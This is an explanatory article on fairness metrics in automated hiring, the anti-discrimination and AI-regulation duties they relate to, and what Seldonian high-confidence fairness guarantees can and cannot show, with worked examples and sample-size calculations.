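# Fairness constraints as a compliance tool: what verifiable guarantees can and cannot show

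## Fairness metrics and the legal duties they are meant to serve

A fairness constraint is a numerical limit on how differently a decision system may treat groups of people. An employer that uses a machine-learning model to shortlist job applicants might require the model to select women at no less than 80% of the rate at which it selects men. Computer scientists have designed training methods that enforce such limits. Some of these methods come with a mathematical guarantee that, under stated assumptions, they have at most a stated probability, such as 5%, of returning a model that breaks the limit.

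An employer has good reason to want such a guarantee. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) observes that many American workers now apply for jobs through AI screeners, and warns that these systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. If a rejected applicant sues or a regulator wants evidence, the employer needs something better than the software vendor's word. A proved bound on a fairness metric may be strong evidence, depending first on which metric it covers. The common metrics measure different things, and in most realistic settings they cannot all be equal across groups at once.

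### What the metrics measure

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* (2023) gives the example of 100 Hispanic women who apply, 40 of whom go forward to an interview, for a selection rate of 40%. The same rules define the impact ratio as a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group.

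In symbols, let A be an applicant's group, let Y be 1 if the applicant is suitable for the job and 0 if not, and let Ŷ be 1 if the model shortlists the applicant and 0 if it does not. P( … | … ) is the probability of what stands before the bar among people who fit the description after it. Then:

Selection rate of group a = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a)

Impact ratio of group a = selection rate of group a ÷ highest selection rate of any group

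Demographic parity is the requirement that selection rates be equal, so that every impact ratio is 1:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Real data almost never produce exact equality, so whoever applies a metric also has to pick a tolerance. The result can depend on whether that tolerance limits the difference between two selection rates or their ratio. Suppose a firm shortlists 6% of men and 2% of women. The difference is 4 percentage points, which is within a limit of 5 points, but the impact ratio is very low at 0.33, meaning women are shortlisted at a third of the rate of men.

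The four-fifths rule, a well-known American rule of thumb, sets the tolerance at a ratio of 0.8. Under the guidelines that contain it (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies will generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it rests on a handful of people. The rule's legal standing is in dispute, since the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute.

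Demographic parity takes no account of who is suitable. That is an advantage when nobody has a trustworthy record of suitability, and a drawback when somebody does. Equalized odds, or equal error rates, brings suitability in. It requires that the model shortlist suitable people at the same rate in each group (the true positive rate), and that it wrongly pass unsuitable people at the same rate in each group (the false positive rate):

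P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

A looser version, equal opportunity, keeps only the condition on suitable people. It appeals in hiring because a suitable applicant whom the model rejects loses a chance they deserved.

Predictive parity, or equal precision, turns the question round. It starts from the people on the shortlist and compares the share of them who are suitable:

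P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) explain the difference by whom each metric matters to. Selection rates and error rates matter to the person being assessed, who wants to know their chance of being selected, while precision matters to the decision maker, who wants shortlisted candidates from every group to be equally likely to be suitable.

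Grazioso and colleagues also describe conditional demographic parity, which compares selection rates only among people who share a characteristic that the employer may legitimately consider, such as qualifications. This can be a sensible refinement, but it requires deciding which characteristics are legitimate. If a qualification is itself a proxy for sex or ethnicity, conditioning on it hides the disparity. Grazioso and colleagues therefore call the choice normative and compare its function to that of objective justification in discrimination law.

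### One shortlist, several answers

In a hypothetical case, 100 men and 100 women apply for the same kind of job. The employer has recorded 50 of the men and 30 of the women as suitable. In both groups, the model shortlists 80% of the suitable applicants and 20% of the unsuitable ones.

The model shortlists 50 men, of whom 40 are suitable and 10 are not. It shortlists 38 women, of whom 24 are suitable (80% of the 30 suitable women) and 14 are not (20% of the 70 unsuitable women). The selection rates are 50% and 38%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.76 and the model fails the four-fifths benchmark. Precision also differs, at 80% for men (40 of 50) and 63% for women (24 of 38). Yet the error rates match exactly, so an employer who had chosen equalized odds as its constraint could show a perfect score even though a lawyer for the rejected women could cite the impact ratio of 0.76.

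The employer could aim at a different metric. The table shows how the women's figures would have to change, using the same 200 applicants. In the first three rows, the men's results stay the same. The last row describes a model that makes no mistakes.

| What the model achieves | Selection rate, men / women | Women's impact ratio | Suitable applicants shortlisted, men / women | Unsuitable applicants passed, men / women | Precision, men / women |
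|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 50% / 38% | 0.76 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 63% |
| Equal precision, same share of suitable people found | 50% / 30% | 0.60 | 80% / 80% | 20% / 9% | 80% / 80% |
| Equal selection rates, best case | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 80% / 100% | 20% / 29% | 80% / 60% |
| No errors | 50% / 30% | 0.60 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

Requiring equal precision widens the selection gap. Requiring equal selection rates closes it, but the employer considers only 30 of the women suitable, so a shortlist with 50 women must include at least 20 whom the employer considers unsuitable.

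The flawless model in the last row misses the four-fifths benchmark by more than a model that is wrong about one applicant in five, while a coin toss would pass with a ratio of 1. More generally, Grazioso and colleagues point out that a perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity only if suitability is unrelated to group membership. Whether that counts against the metric depends on how much one trusts the records. If past managers underrated women, a model with "no errors" is one that agrees with those managers, and there is some reason to use a metric that doesn't depend on their judgments.

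The figures also depend on how many applicants the employer records as suitable. If it had recorded a third of the women as suitable instead of 30%, the same model with the same error rates would have selected 40% of all the women and exactly met the benchmark.

### Why the metrics conflict

This problem became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk label. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and showed that both claims were correct. The score roughly satisfied predictive parity at the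 cutoffs of interest but badly failed equal error rates, and given the data, it could hardly have satisfied both.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group that truly has the property in question (here, being suitable). Let PPV stand for precision, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, the share of suitable people whom the model misses. On any shortlist, the ratio of unsuitable to suitable people is (1 − PPV) / PPV. One can also build that ratio from the group as a whole: the unsuitable people who get through make up (1 − p) × FPR of the group, and the suitable ones p × (1 − FNR). Setting the two versions equal and rearranging gives Chouldechova's equation:

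FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If precision and the false negative rate are the same for two groups, everything on the right-hand side is the same except p / (1 − p). If the base rates differ, the false positive rates must also differ, unless both are zero. For the women in the example, a base rate of 0.3, precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 give a false positive rate of about 0.086, which is the 9% in the second row of the table. For the men, with a base rate of 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.2. In Broward County, the recorded rates of reoffending were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, and that difference was enough to force the imbalance that ProPublica found.

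Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for models that output a probability rather than a yes or no. They showed that a model can meet three conditions at once only if the two groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction. The first condition, calibration within groups, means that among people in each group who are given a 70% chance of having the predicted property, about 70% have it. The second, balance for the positive class, means that people who have the property receive the same average predicted probability in each group. The third, balance for the negative class, is the same requirement for people who lack the property.

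Requiring only approximate equality does not generally remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues' second theorem shows that a rule can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. Allowing small differences therefore helps when the groups are already close, as in the variant where a third of the women were suitable. Replacing the algorithm with a panel of recruiters would not remove the conflict, since the theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

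Under these results, an employer can still satisfy any one of the metrics, and often a loose version of two, but not "fairness" in general. The employer has to choose between metrics, and mathematics cannot settle that choice. Chouldechova similarly calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and adds that the harm from a given imbalance depends on how people use the score. Consider a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk label brings the maximum penalty and a low-risk label the minimum. The average extra punishment for one group equals the gap between the groups' rates of high-risk labels, multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the label instead brings a place on a support programme, the same gap may benefit the group labelled high-risk more often.

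### Two kinds of law

An employer cannot choose a fairness metric by mathematics alone, and the law mostly does not specify one either, partly because two different kinds of law apply.

The older kind of legal duty comes from anti-discrimination law, which forbids certain ways of treating people on account of protected characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability. It applies to a shortlisting model just as it does to a written test or an interviewer's hunch. Courts and agencies usually apply it after someone complains, and they judge the particular practice in its circumstances.

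Under European Union law, direct discrimination occurs when an organisation treats a person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

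The American terms are roughly parallel. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes disparate treatment as intentional discrimination on the basis of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact occurs when a practice disproportionately burdens a protected group, and it requires no proof of intent. An employer can defend such a practice by justifying it, which in hiring typically means showing that it measures something the job requires.

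Chien and colleagues collected 15 civil enforcement actions over algorithms, two of which show the contrast between differential treatment and disparate impact. The EEOC alleged that recruiting software at the tutoring company iTutor applied a rule that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, which is differential treatment. Rental applicants in Massachusetts alleged that a tenant-screening score from SafeRent Solutions had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. That claim concerns the score's effects and does not require a rule that mentions race. Both cases settled.

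Computer scientists have borrowed these legal terms and, according to Chien and colleagues, oversimplified them. Technical papers often equate disparate treatment with using a protected characteristic as an input, and disparate impact with unequal outcomes. Both definitions leave out distinctions that matter in court. An employer can leave sex out of the data and still use a close proxy for it, and an unequal outcome may have a good justification. Machine-learning papers also discuss the four-fifths rule far more than its modest role in the law warrants.

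AI regulation, which is newer, instead requires organisations to test, document or disclose, often before they use a system and whether or not anyone has complained. Under New York City's rules, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published the selection rates and impact ratios on its website. The rules set no minimum ratio. The employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.76 and keep using the model without breaching the audit requirement, but a rejected applicant could use that figure as initial evidence for a disparate impact claim.

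The EU's AI Act is much broader and less specific about numbers. From 2 December 2027, according to Grazioso and colleagues, it will require developers of high-risk systems, including recruitment software, to examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures. They point out that the Act does not specify how to measure bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that the biases covered include those likely to lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. A developer who wants to know which disparities to look for therefore has to turn to anti-discrimination law, which works case by case and has no official metric either.

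This looseness causes practical problems. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring systems that employers assemble from several vendors' components. If one vendor tunes its component for equal selection rates and another for equal error rates, the combined system may satisfy neither, and each company can still claim to have done its part. According to the same paper, a system can also pass New York's audit, which covers only selection, while other forms of discrimination persist.

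### From a metric to a legal duty

According to *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a European court may find a system discriminatory although it looks fair on a particular metric, and a disadvantage that shows up clearly in the metric may be lawful because the practice is justified and proportionate. A shortlist with an impact ratio of 0.76 could survive a legal challenge if it reflects what the job demands. An employer with a ratio of 1 could still lose. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, explains that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the totals while individual members of the group still face different rules from everyone else.

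Fairness metrics can still be useful as evidence. In EU law a statistical disparity can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the employer, and under the American guidelines a low impact ratio prompts a demand for justification. An employer who can show that there is no such disparity has removed the usual starting point of a case. But the ordinary way of reporting a metric is weak evidence of this. Ferrara describes the usual practice as computing a single value on a test set and comparing it with a fixed threshold, ignoring the uncertainty that comes with small groups. If a model's true selection rate for women is 38%, a test on 100 women will often give a figure as low as 30% or as high as 46%. With a men's rate of 50%, those figures give impact ratios of 0.60 and 0.92.

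A high-confidence guarantee addresses this weakness. It replaces "the ratio was 0.82 when we measured it" with "our training procedure had at most a 5% chance of returning a model whose ratio is below 0.8." The second statement is better and can be proved, but it is still about a metric. The employer's legal duty concerns real applicants and a practice that a court or regulator will judge on its circumstances, so other conditions must hold before the proof can show that the employer has met that duty.

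## How a model is trained to meet a fairness limit with a stated probability

Most methods for training a fair model check the fairness limit on the same records that the model learns from. For example, an employer supplies data on past applicants, and the software searches for a model that predicts well while keeping the gap between men and women within the limit. The resulting model meets the limit, or nearly meets it, on those applicants. It may still break the limit on the next thousand, because the search tries many models and some will look fair on a particular set of records by luck.

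Methods with a high-confidence guarantee test a candidate model on records that were not used to find it, and return the model only if it passes. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) set out the best-known framework of this kind in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call algorithms that fit it Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

### What goes wrong in ordinary training

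Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with simulated job applicants. Each applicant has a true aptitude, mostly between −3 and 3, and a résumé score, which is the aptitude plus random noise. Half the applicants belong to group A, where the average aptitude is 1, and half to group B, where it is −1. Standard linear regression on the résumé scores, without the group labels, underestimates aptitude in group A by a third of a point on average and overestimates it in group B by the same amount.

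The records in this example are unbiased, and more of them would not help. Because résumés are noisy, the most accurate prediction is two-thirds of the résumé score, which pulls every prediction towards the overall average of zero. That hurts group A, which is above the average, and helps group B.

A common remedy is to penalise the gap. The software then minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

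where λ sets how much the gap counts. The user has to pick λ, and the right value depends on facts about the applicants that the user usually doesn't have. In the simulation a λ of about 4.9 brought the average gap down to 0.1, but Thomas and colleagues could find that value only by generating far more data than an employer would own. Even a well-chosen λ controls only the gap in the training records. In a small sample that gap can be zero while the gap among future applicants is large.

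Software written specifically for fairness has related weaknesses. Microsoft's Fairlearn package can estimate an upper limit on how unfair a model is, but it does not use the estimate to limit the chance of returning an unfair model. A method called Fairness Constraints replaces the impact ratio with the covariance between group membership and the model's output, which is easier to optimise, but a model can meet the limit on covariance and still fail the limit on the ratio.

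### The procedure, step by step

A Seldonian algorithm starts from a formula that the user writes. Let θ stand for a model and g(θ) for a measure of its unfairness, arranged so that the model is acceptable when g(θ) is zero or less. For an employer who wants women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's, a suitable formula is

g(θ) = 0.8 × men's selection rate − women's selection rate

The user also picks a tolerance δ (delta), the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a model with g(θ) above zero. A common choice is 0.05. The user does not need to know the value of g for any particular model. Thomas and colleagues consider this a main attraction of the framework, because a hiring manager can state the requirement and the algorithm's designer is responsible for making the software meet it. *Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues) describes free software in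 which users assemble the formula on screen from blocks such as "positive rate for men".

The algorithm then randomly divides the data D into two parts, D1 and D2. Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithm puts 20% of the records in D1 and 80% in D2.

Candidate selection uses only D1. It searches for the most accurate model that seems likely to pass the later test on D2, and it doubles the test's predicted statistical margin to allow for error. Without the doubling, it would often select a model that barely qualifies on D1 and then fails on D2.

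The safety test uses only D2. It computes U, an upper confidence bound that the candidate's true unfairness g(θ) exceeds with probability at most δ. If U is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The algorithm returns an unfair model with probability at most δ. An unfair model has g(θ) above zero, and the algorithm returns a model only if U is zero or less, so it can return an unfair model only when the true g(θ) is higher than U. This happens with probability at most δ for any model chosen without using D2, and the candidate was chosen that way.

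This argument does not depend on how the candidate was found. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E*, a guide to the same toolkit, notes that any search method is valid as long as it uses none of the safety data. The candidate can be a neural network or a simple weighted sum. However, the current version of the toolkit cannot train random forests or support vector machines, two common kinds of model, according to Seldonian ML's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit*.

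### What the 5% refers to

In symbols, with a for the training algorithm and a(D) for whatever it returns from the data D, the guarantee is

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

Only the data is random in this statement. If an employer could draw many complete data sets from the same pool of applicants and run the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return a model that breaks the limit.

The 5% is the failure rate allowed for the training procedure, and "No Solution Found" counts as a success. The guarantee does not mean that a particular model has a 95% probability of being fair, because that model either meets the limit or doesn't.

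Counting the runs that return no model can matter a lot. Suppose 1,000 employers each run the algorithm on their own data, and 900 get "No Solution Found". Of the 100 models returned, 60 meet the limit and 40 break it. The guarantee holds, since 40 out of 1,000 is 4%, below the 5% allowed. But 40% of the models in use are unfair, so a regulator who sees only those models would be badly wrong to assume that at most 5% break the limit. The two percentages are close when the algorithm nearly always returns a model, so it helps to know how often it returns none.

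In other respects, the 5% figure is pessimistic. It applies to a model just on the wrong side of the limit, and a model further past it is less likely to pass. For example, a model that selects 40% of men and 30% of women, a ratio of 0.75, would pass about 0.6% of the time if tested on 650 people from each group with the normal approximation described below.

An employer may want several limits at once, each with its own δ. If the limits for sex, ethnicity and age each have a δ of 5%, the chance that the returned model breaks at least one could be as high as 15%. To keep the overall chance to 5%, the employer has to write the three limits as a single constraint or divide the 5% among them.

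### When there is no solution

The message "No Solution Found" can mean that there is too little data or that the requirements conflict. In the simulation with groups A and B, no model can give both groups similar average predictions and similar average errors, so a user who asks for both should, with high probability, get no model. The same is true for an employer who asks for a combination of metrics that Chouldechova's equation rules out. *AI Safety*, an overview by the University of Massachusetts researchers behind the framework, explains that an algorithm required to give certainty instead of a high probability would be unable to return any model.

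Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that an algorithm that never returns a model satisfies the guarantee but is useless. They therefore require algorithms to meet the guarantee and treat accuracy as the goal, so a better Seldonian algorithm finds an acceptable model more often.

They suggest that a user who gets no model should go back to the process that was in place before. This is sensible for an insulin pump whose settings a doctor has already approved. It is less reassuring in hiring. "No Solution Found" counts as fair by definition, but the old process, such as a recruiter's judgement or last year's software, may have a worse impact ratio than the model that just failed.

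### How many applicants the test needs

The amount of data depends mainly on how the safety test computes U. One option is Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of bounded quantities. For m independent observations that lie within a range of width b, the upper bound on the true average is

observed average + b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2m )

This holds at any sample size and whatever the distribution of the data. Student's t-test, which is standard in medicine and the social sciences, gives a narrower bound:

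observed average + t × s / √m

Here s is the sample standard deviation and t is a number from a published table, about 1.645 for large samples when δ is 0.05. The t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve. This is nearly true for large samples but not exact, so the real failure rate can be somewhat above δ. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian.

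Consider a candidate model that selects 40% of the men and 36% of the women in D2, which contains n people from each group. The ratio is 0.9 and the employer needs 0.8. With Hoeffding's inequality, the test can put an upper bound on the men's rate and a lower bound on the women's rate. Each gets half of δ, or 0.025, so that the chance of either being wrong is at most 0.05. The margin on each rate is

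h = √( ln(1/0.025) / 2n ) = √( 3.689 / 2n )

The model passes if it would meet the limit even with both margins against it:

0.8 × (0.40 + h) − (0.36 − h) ≤ 0

1.8h ≤ 0.04, so h ≤ 0.02222

n ≥ 3.689 / (2 × 0.02222²) ≈ 3,700

With a normal approximation, which is almost identical to the t-test at these sample sizes, the test can treat g as one quantity. Its standard error is √(0.384/n), because 0.8² × 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.384. The model passes if

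1.645 × √(0.384/n) ≤ 0.04

n ≥ 1.645² × 0.384 / 0.04² ≈ 650

So the exact guarantee requires nearly six times as many people as the approximate one. Hoeffding's inequality accounts for only part of the difference, because the first calculation also bounds the two rates separately, which loosens the result. The table separates the two effects.

| People needed per group | Separate bounds on the two rates | One bound on g |
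|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | about 3,700 | about 1,540 |
| Normal approximation | about 1,830 | about 650 |

An employer should plan for more people than these figures, which cover only the safety test. If D2 is 80% of the data, 3,700 people per group in D2 means about 4,700 per group in total. The figures also assume that the observed rates are exactly 40% and 36%. If those are the true rates, the observed ones will be less favourable about half the time, and the model will then fail at these sample sizes. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need about 2,060 people per group with the single normal bound or 6,560 with separate Hoeffding bounds.

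The number of people required also rises steeply as a model gets closer to the limit. If the candidate selects 34% of women instead of 36%, the ratio is still 0.85, but the margin in g halves from 0.04 to 0.02 and the Hoeffding test needs four times as many people, about 14,900 per group. Small groups are the hardest case. Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithm compares people in pairs, one from each group, so an employer with 50,000 male and 400 female applicants has at most 400 pairs.

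This puts pressure on users to choose the approximate t-test, which is usually reasonable. The test is least reliable for rare events. Suppose an employer wants to show that its software wrongly rejects at most 1% of highly qualified women, but the true figure is 2% and D2 contains 100 such women. There is a 13% chance that the software wrongly rejects none of them. In that case the sample has no variation, so the t-test's margin is zero and the software passes. The risk of wrongly approving the software is therefore 13%, not 5%. With Hoeffding's inequality, the software could never pass on 100 records, because the margin alone is 12 percentage points.

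A company that says its model comes with a guarantee should therefore say which bound it used. Hoag and colleagues say the toolkit provably guarantees the user's requirements, but *Tutorial E* states that it supports only quasi-Seldonian algorithms. Seldonian ML makes the same point in a credit risk tutorial that uses the t-test. Thomas and colleagues warn against calling a quasi-Seldonian algorithm Seldonian on condition that the data follow a bell curve, when real data only roughly do.

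### Trying again until something passes

The guarantee covers only one run, but few machine-learning teams stop there, and a team that gets "No Solution Found" has a strong reason to change the inputs and try again.

Suppose a team makes twenty attempts, each with fresh data, and each candidate is just on the wrong side of the limit, so that it has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times, or about 0.36. The chance that at least one unfair model passes is

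1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The team could then present the successful run, with a correct calculation and a δ of 5%, even though its process had a 64% chance of approving an unfair model.

Most teams would not have fresh data for every attempt. If they reuse the same safety data, the attempts are no longer independent and the 64% figure doesn't apply. The situation may be worse, because each failure reveals something about D2 that influences the next candidate. The proof no longer covers that candidate, since it requires one chosen without any knowledge of D2. Thomas and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single run. An algorithm that checks every possible model against the same data and picks freely among those that pass can have a failure probability as high as δ times the number of models.

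The developer can correct for this by setting the number of attempts in advance and dividing δ by it. For twenty attempts at an overall 5%, each test has to use a δ of 0.25%. If all twenty candidates are fixed before anyone looks at D2, they can share the same safety data. In the example with rates of 40% and 36%, the Hoeffding test would then need about 6,770 people per group instead of 3,700. That is less than double the data for twenty times as many attempts, so the correction is practical. But it depends on someone counting every attempt, because the failed ones leave no trace in the finished model.

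### The student-grades experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on records of 43,303 students in Brazil. They used nine entrance-exam scores to predict each student's average grade, on a scale from 0 to 4, over the first three semesters at university. A university could use such predictions to filter applications, much as employers filter résumés.

Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) all predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with average errors that differed by about 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian versions had a limit of 0.05 with δ at 0.05. Their measured differences were between 0.01 and 0.03, and they were slightly less accurate overall. Ordinary regression with a penalty had a difference of 0.26 with λ at 0.1 and 0.04 with λ at 1, although Thomas and colleagues judged that even the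 λ = 1 version would exceed the limit more than 5% of the time.

The quasi-Seldonian methods returned a model in all 43,303 training runs. Each run left out one student and trained on all the others, so the runs used almost identical data. The result shows that the methods work with about 43,000 records, but it provides little evidence about how often they would fail on new samples.

Thomas and colleagues addressed that question in a further experiment. They turned the task into a yes-or-no prediction of whether a student would average at least 3.0, and imposed five fairness constraints, one at a time, with δ set to 0.05. None of the models used sex as an input.

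| Constraint | Limit |
|---|---|
| Disparate impact | the lower selection rate is at least 80% of the higher |
| Demographic parity | selection rates differ by at most 15 percentage points |
| Equal opportunity | false negative rates differ by at most 20 points |
| Predictive equality | false positive rates differ by at most 20 points |
| Equalized odds | the gaps in the two error rates add up to at most 35 points |

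The experiment used 250 random samples for each amount of training data. Every method was trained on each sample, and the resulting models were checked on students outside it. The standard methods typically broke the limits regardless of sample size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints did better, but each failed under at least one fairness definition, and on small samples they often failed even on the definitions they were designed for. The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian methods kept their failure rates below the allowed 5% for all five constraints at every sample size.

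The drawbacks appeared mostly at small sample sizes, where the algorithms often returned no model and the models they did return could be less accurate. With enough data, their accuracy was comparable to that of the best alternatives, many of which were unfair. The limits were also fairly loose. The one for demographic parity would allow a model to select 40% of men and 25% of women. A tighter limit would have required more data and probably made the models less accurate.

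Seldonian ML later repeated the experiment with the toolkit, using 50 samples for each amount of data and a newer version of Fairlearn. The new Fairlearn models reached nearly the best possible accuracy with almost any amount of data, but they still broke the limits. For disparate impact, they did so with high probability for most amounts of data. The quasi-Seldonian models needed the most data and were the only ones that always met the limits. This is useful confirmation, but it comes from the group that developed the framework and uses data on the same students.

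The choice of bound made a much bigger difference in the simulation with groups A and B than it did here. With the gap limited to 0.1, the version using Hoeffding's inequality needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed around 10,000. The Hoeffding version never returned a model that broke the limit in 200 trials at each sample size. The user had allowed a failure rate of up to 5%, so this version was stricter than required and needed more data as a result.

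### Learning from past decisions

The grades data include an outcome for every student, but lenders and employers rarely have outcomes for every applicant. A bank, for example, learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan.

Metevier, Giguere and colleagues (2019), in *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees*, extended the approach to such records. An offline contextual bandit algorithm learns a decision rule from a log of past decisions and their results. Their version, RobinHood, estimates how a new rule would have performed by giving more weight to logged decisions that the new rule would make more often than the old one did. It then selects a candidate rule and runs a safety test, as before. Users can write their own fairness definitions, and the paper proves that the probability of RobinHood returning an unfair rule is no higher than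 the limit the user sets.

RobinHood also has a proof that addresses the concern that an algorithm might never return a rule. If some rule meets the limit with room to spare, then under some technical conditions the probability that RobinHood returns a fair rule approaches 100% as the amount of data grows. The theorem does not establish how much data is enough.

Metevier and colleagues tested RobinHood on online tutoring, loan approval and predicting reoffending. For tutoring, they ran a study with real users and wrote several fairness definitions of their own. For loan approval, they used a public data set of German borrowers, and for reoffending, they used the data ProPublica released in the COMPAS dispute. In all three, RobinHood found fair rules that performed about as well as those from other bandit algorithms.

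In the NeurIPS reviews of the RobinHood paper (2019), one reviewer was uneasy about the word "fair", arguing that the paper contributes a way of making a model adhere to statistical properties, and that particular fairness metrics are just examples of such properties. The objection is right, since RobinHood would enforce a badly chosen formula as reliably as a good one. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) argues that RobinHood's trial-and-error search and strict guarantee make it hard to use on large data sets with many variables, and might force severe trade-offs between performance and fairness.

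### What newer methods have changed

Newer work has done more to extend the guarantee than to reduce the data it needs. There are variants for populations that change after training, and *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) covers effects that appear only some time after a decision. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) applies the guarantee to a representation, a processed version of people's data that other models use as input. With probability at least 1 − δ, no model built on that representation alone can have a gap in selection rates above the chosen limit. This could help with hiring systems that combine several vendors' components, at least when equal selection rates are the goal. According to the paper, however, no useful algorithm may be able to provide the guarantee when the limit, δ and the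 data set are all very small.

The toolkit's rerun of the grades experiment showed a slight saving, which Seldonian ML attributes to a better search for the candidate. Thomas and colleagues had suggested replacing Hoeffding's inequality with tighter bounds that account for how much the data vary. This should especially help users who want an exact guarantee, which currently takes several times as much data as the t-test.

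Other tests could not manage with much less data than the t-test, though. A sample of a few hundred people per group is often too small to distinguish a true ratio of 0.9 from one of 0.8, whatever software the employer uses. A better search can still reduce the data needed by finding candidate models further inside the limit, if such models exist and are accurate enough to be worth using.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate one that somebody else has already trained. An employer that buys its screening model could still run the safety test on it, using data from its own applicants as D2. If the model fails, the test provides no way to repair it, so the employer has to ask the vendor for another one or train its own.

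## What the guarantee assumes about labels, groups and future cases

A high-confidence guarantee assumes that the records used in the safety test give each person's outcome and group correctly, and that future applicants will resemble past ones. It covers only the model's output, while the final decision usually also depends on a cut-off and on the people who review the results. More data won't fix any of this. For example, if the records are wrong, a larger sample gives a tighter bound on the wrong quantity.

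### When the labels repeat an old judgement

A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, such as a manager's rating. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, the employer had recorded 50 men and 30 women as suitable, and the model made errors at the same rate in both groups. Suppose that 50 of the women were really suitable and that past managers overlooked 20 of them. Because the model learned from those managers' ratings, it shortlists a fifth of those 20 women, the same share as for anyone else with a poor rating.

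| | Men | Women, by the managers' ratings | Women, by true suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 40 (80%) | 24 (80%) | 28 (56%) |
| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Measured against the ratings, this model satisfies equalized odds exactly and, with enough data, would pass a safety test for that constraint. But a suitable woman has a 56% chance of reaching the shortlist, compared with 80% for a suitable man.

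*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measured how much damage such labels do on seven public data sets. The researchers changed some of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones in the training data but not in the test data. One task was to predict from census records who earns more than $50,000. With the original labels, the share of high earners whom the model correctly identified was 8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Changing a fifth of the women's favourable labels widened the gap to 21 points, and changing all of them widened it to 55.

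The effect was much weaker on some other data sets, including the COMPAS records. The worst results mostly came from data in which the remaining features reveal the protected characteristic almost perfectly, so a model can learn to score a group lower without being given group membership explicitly.

Collecting more data on the disadvantaged group, a common response to bias, made little difference in these experiments. Even removing the group from the training data entirely barely changed the gap in most cases. When a fifth of the group's favourable labels were wrong, leaving the group out gave a slightly smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, although most of those differences were within the noise.

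The researchers could see this because they had kept test data with the original labels. An employer whose safety data and training data come from the same managers has no such labels for comparison.

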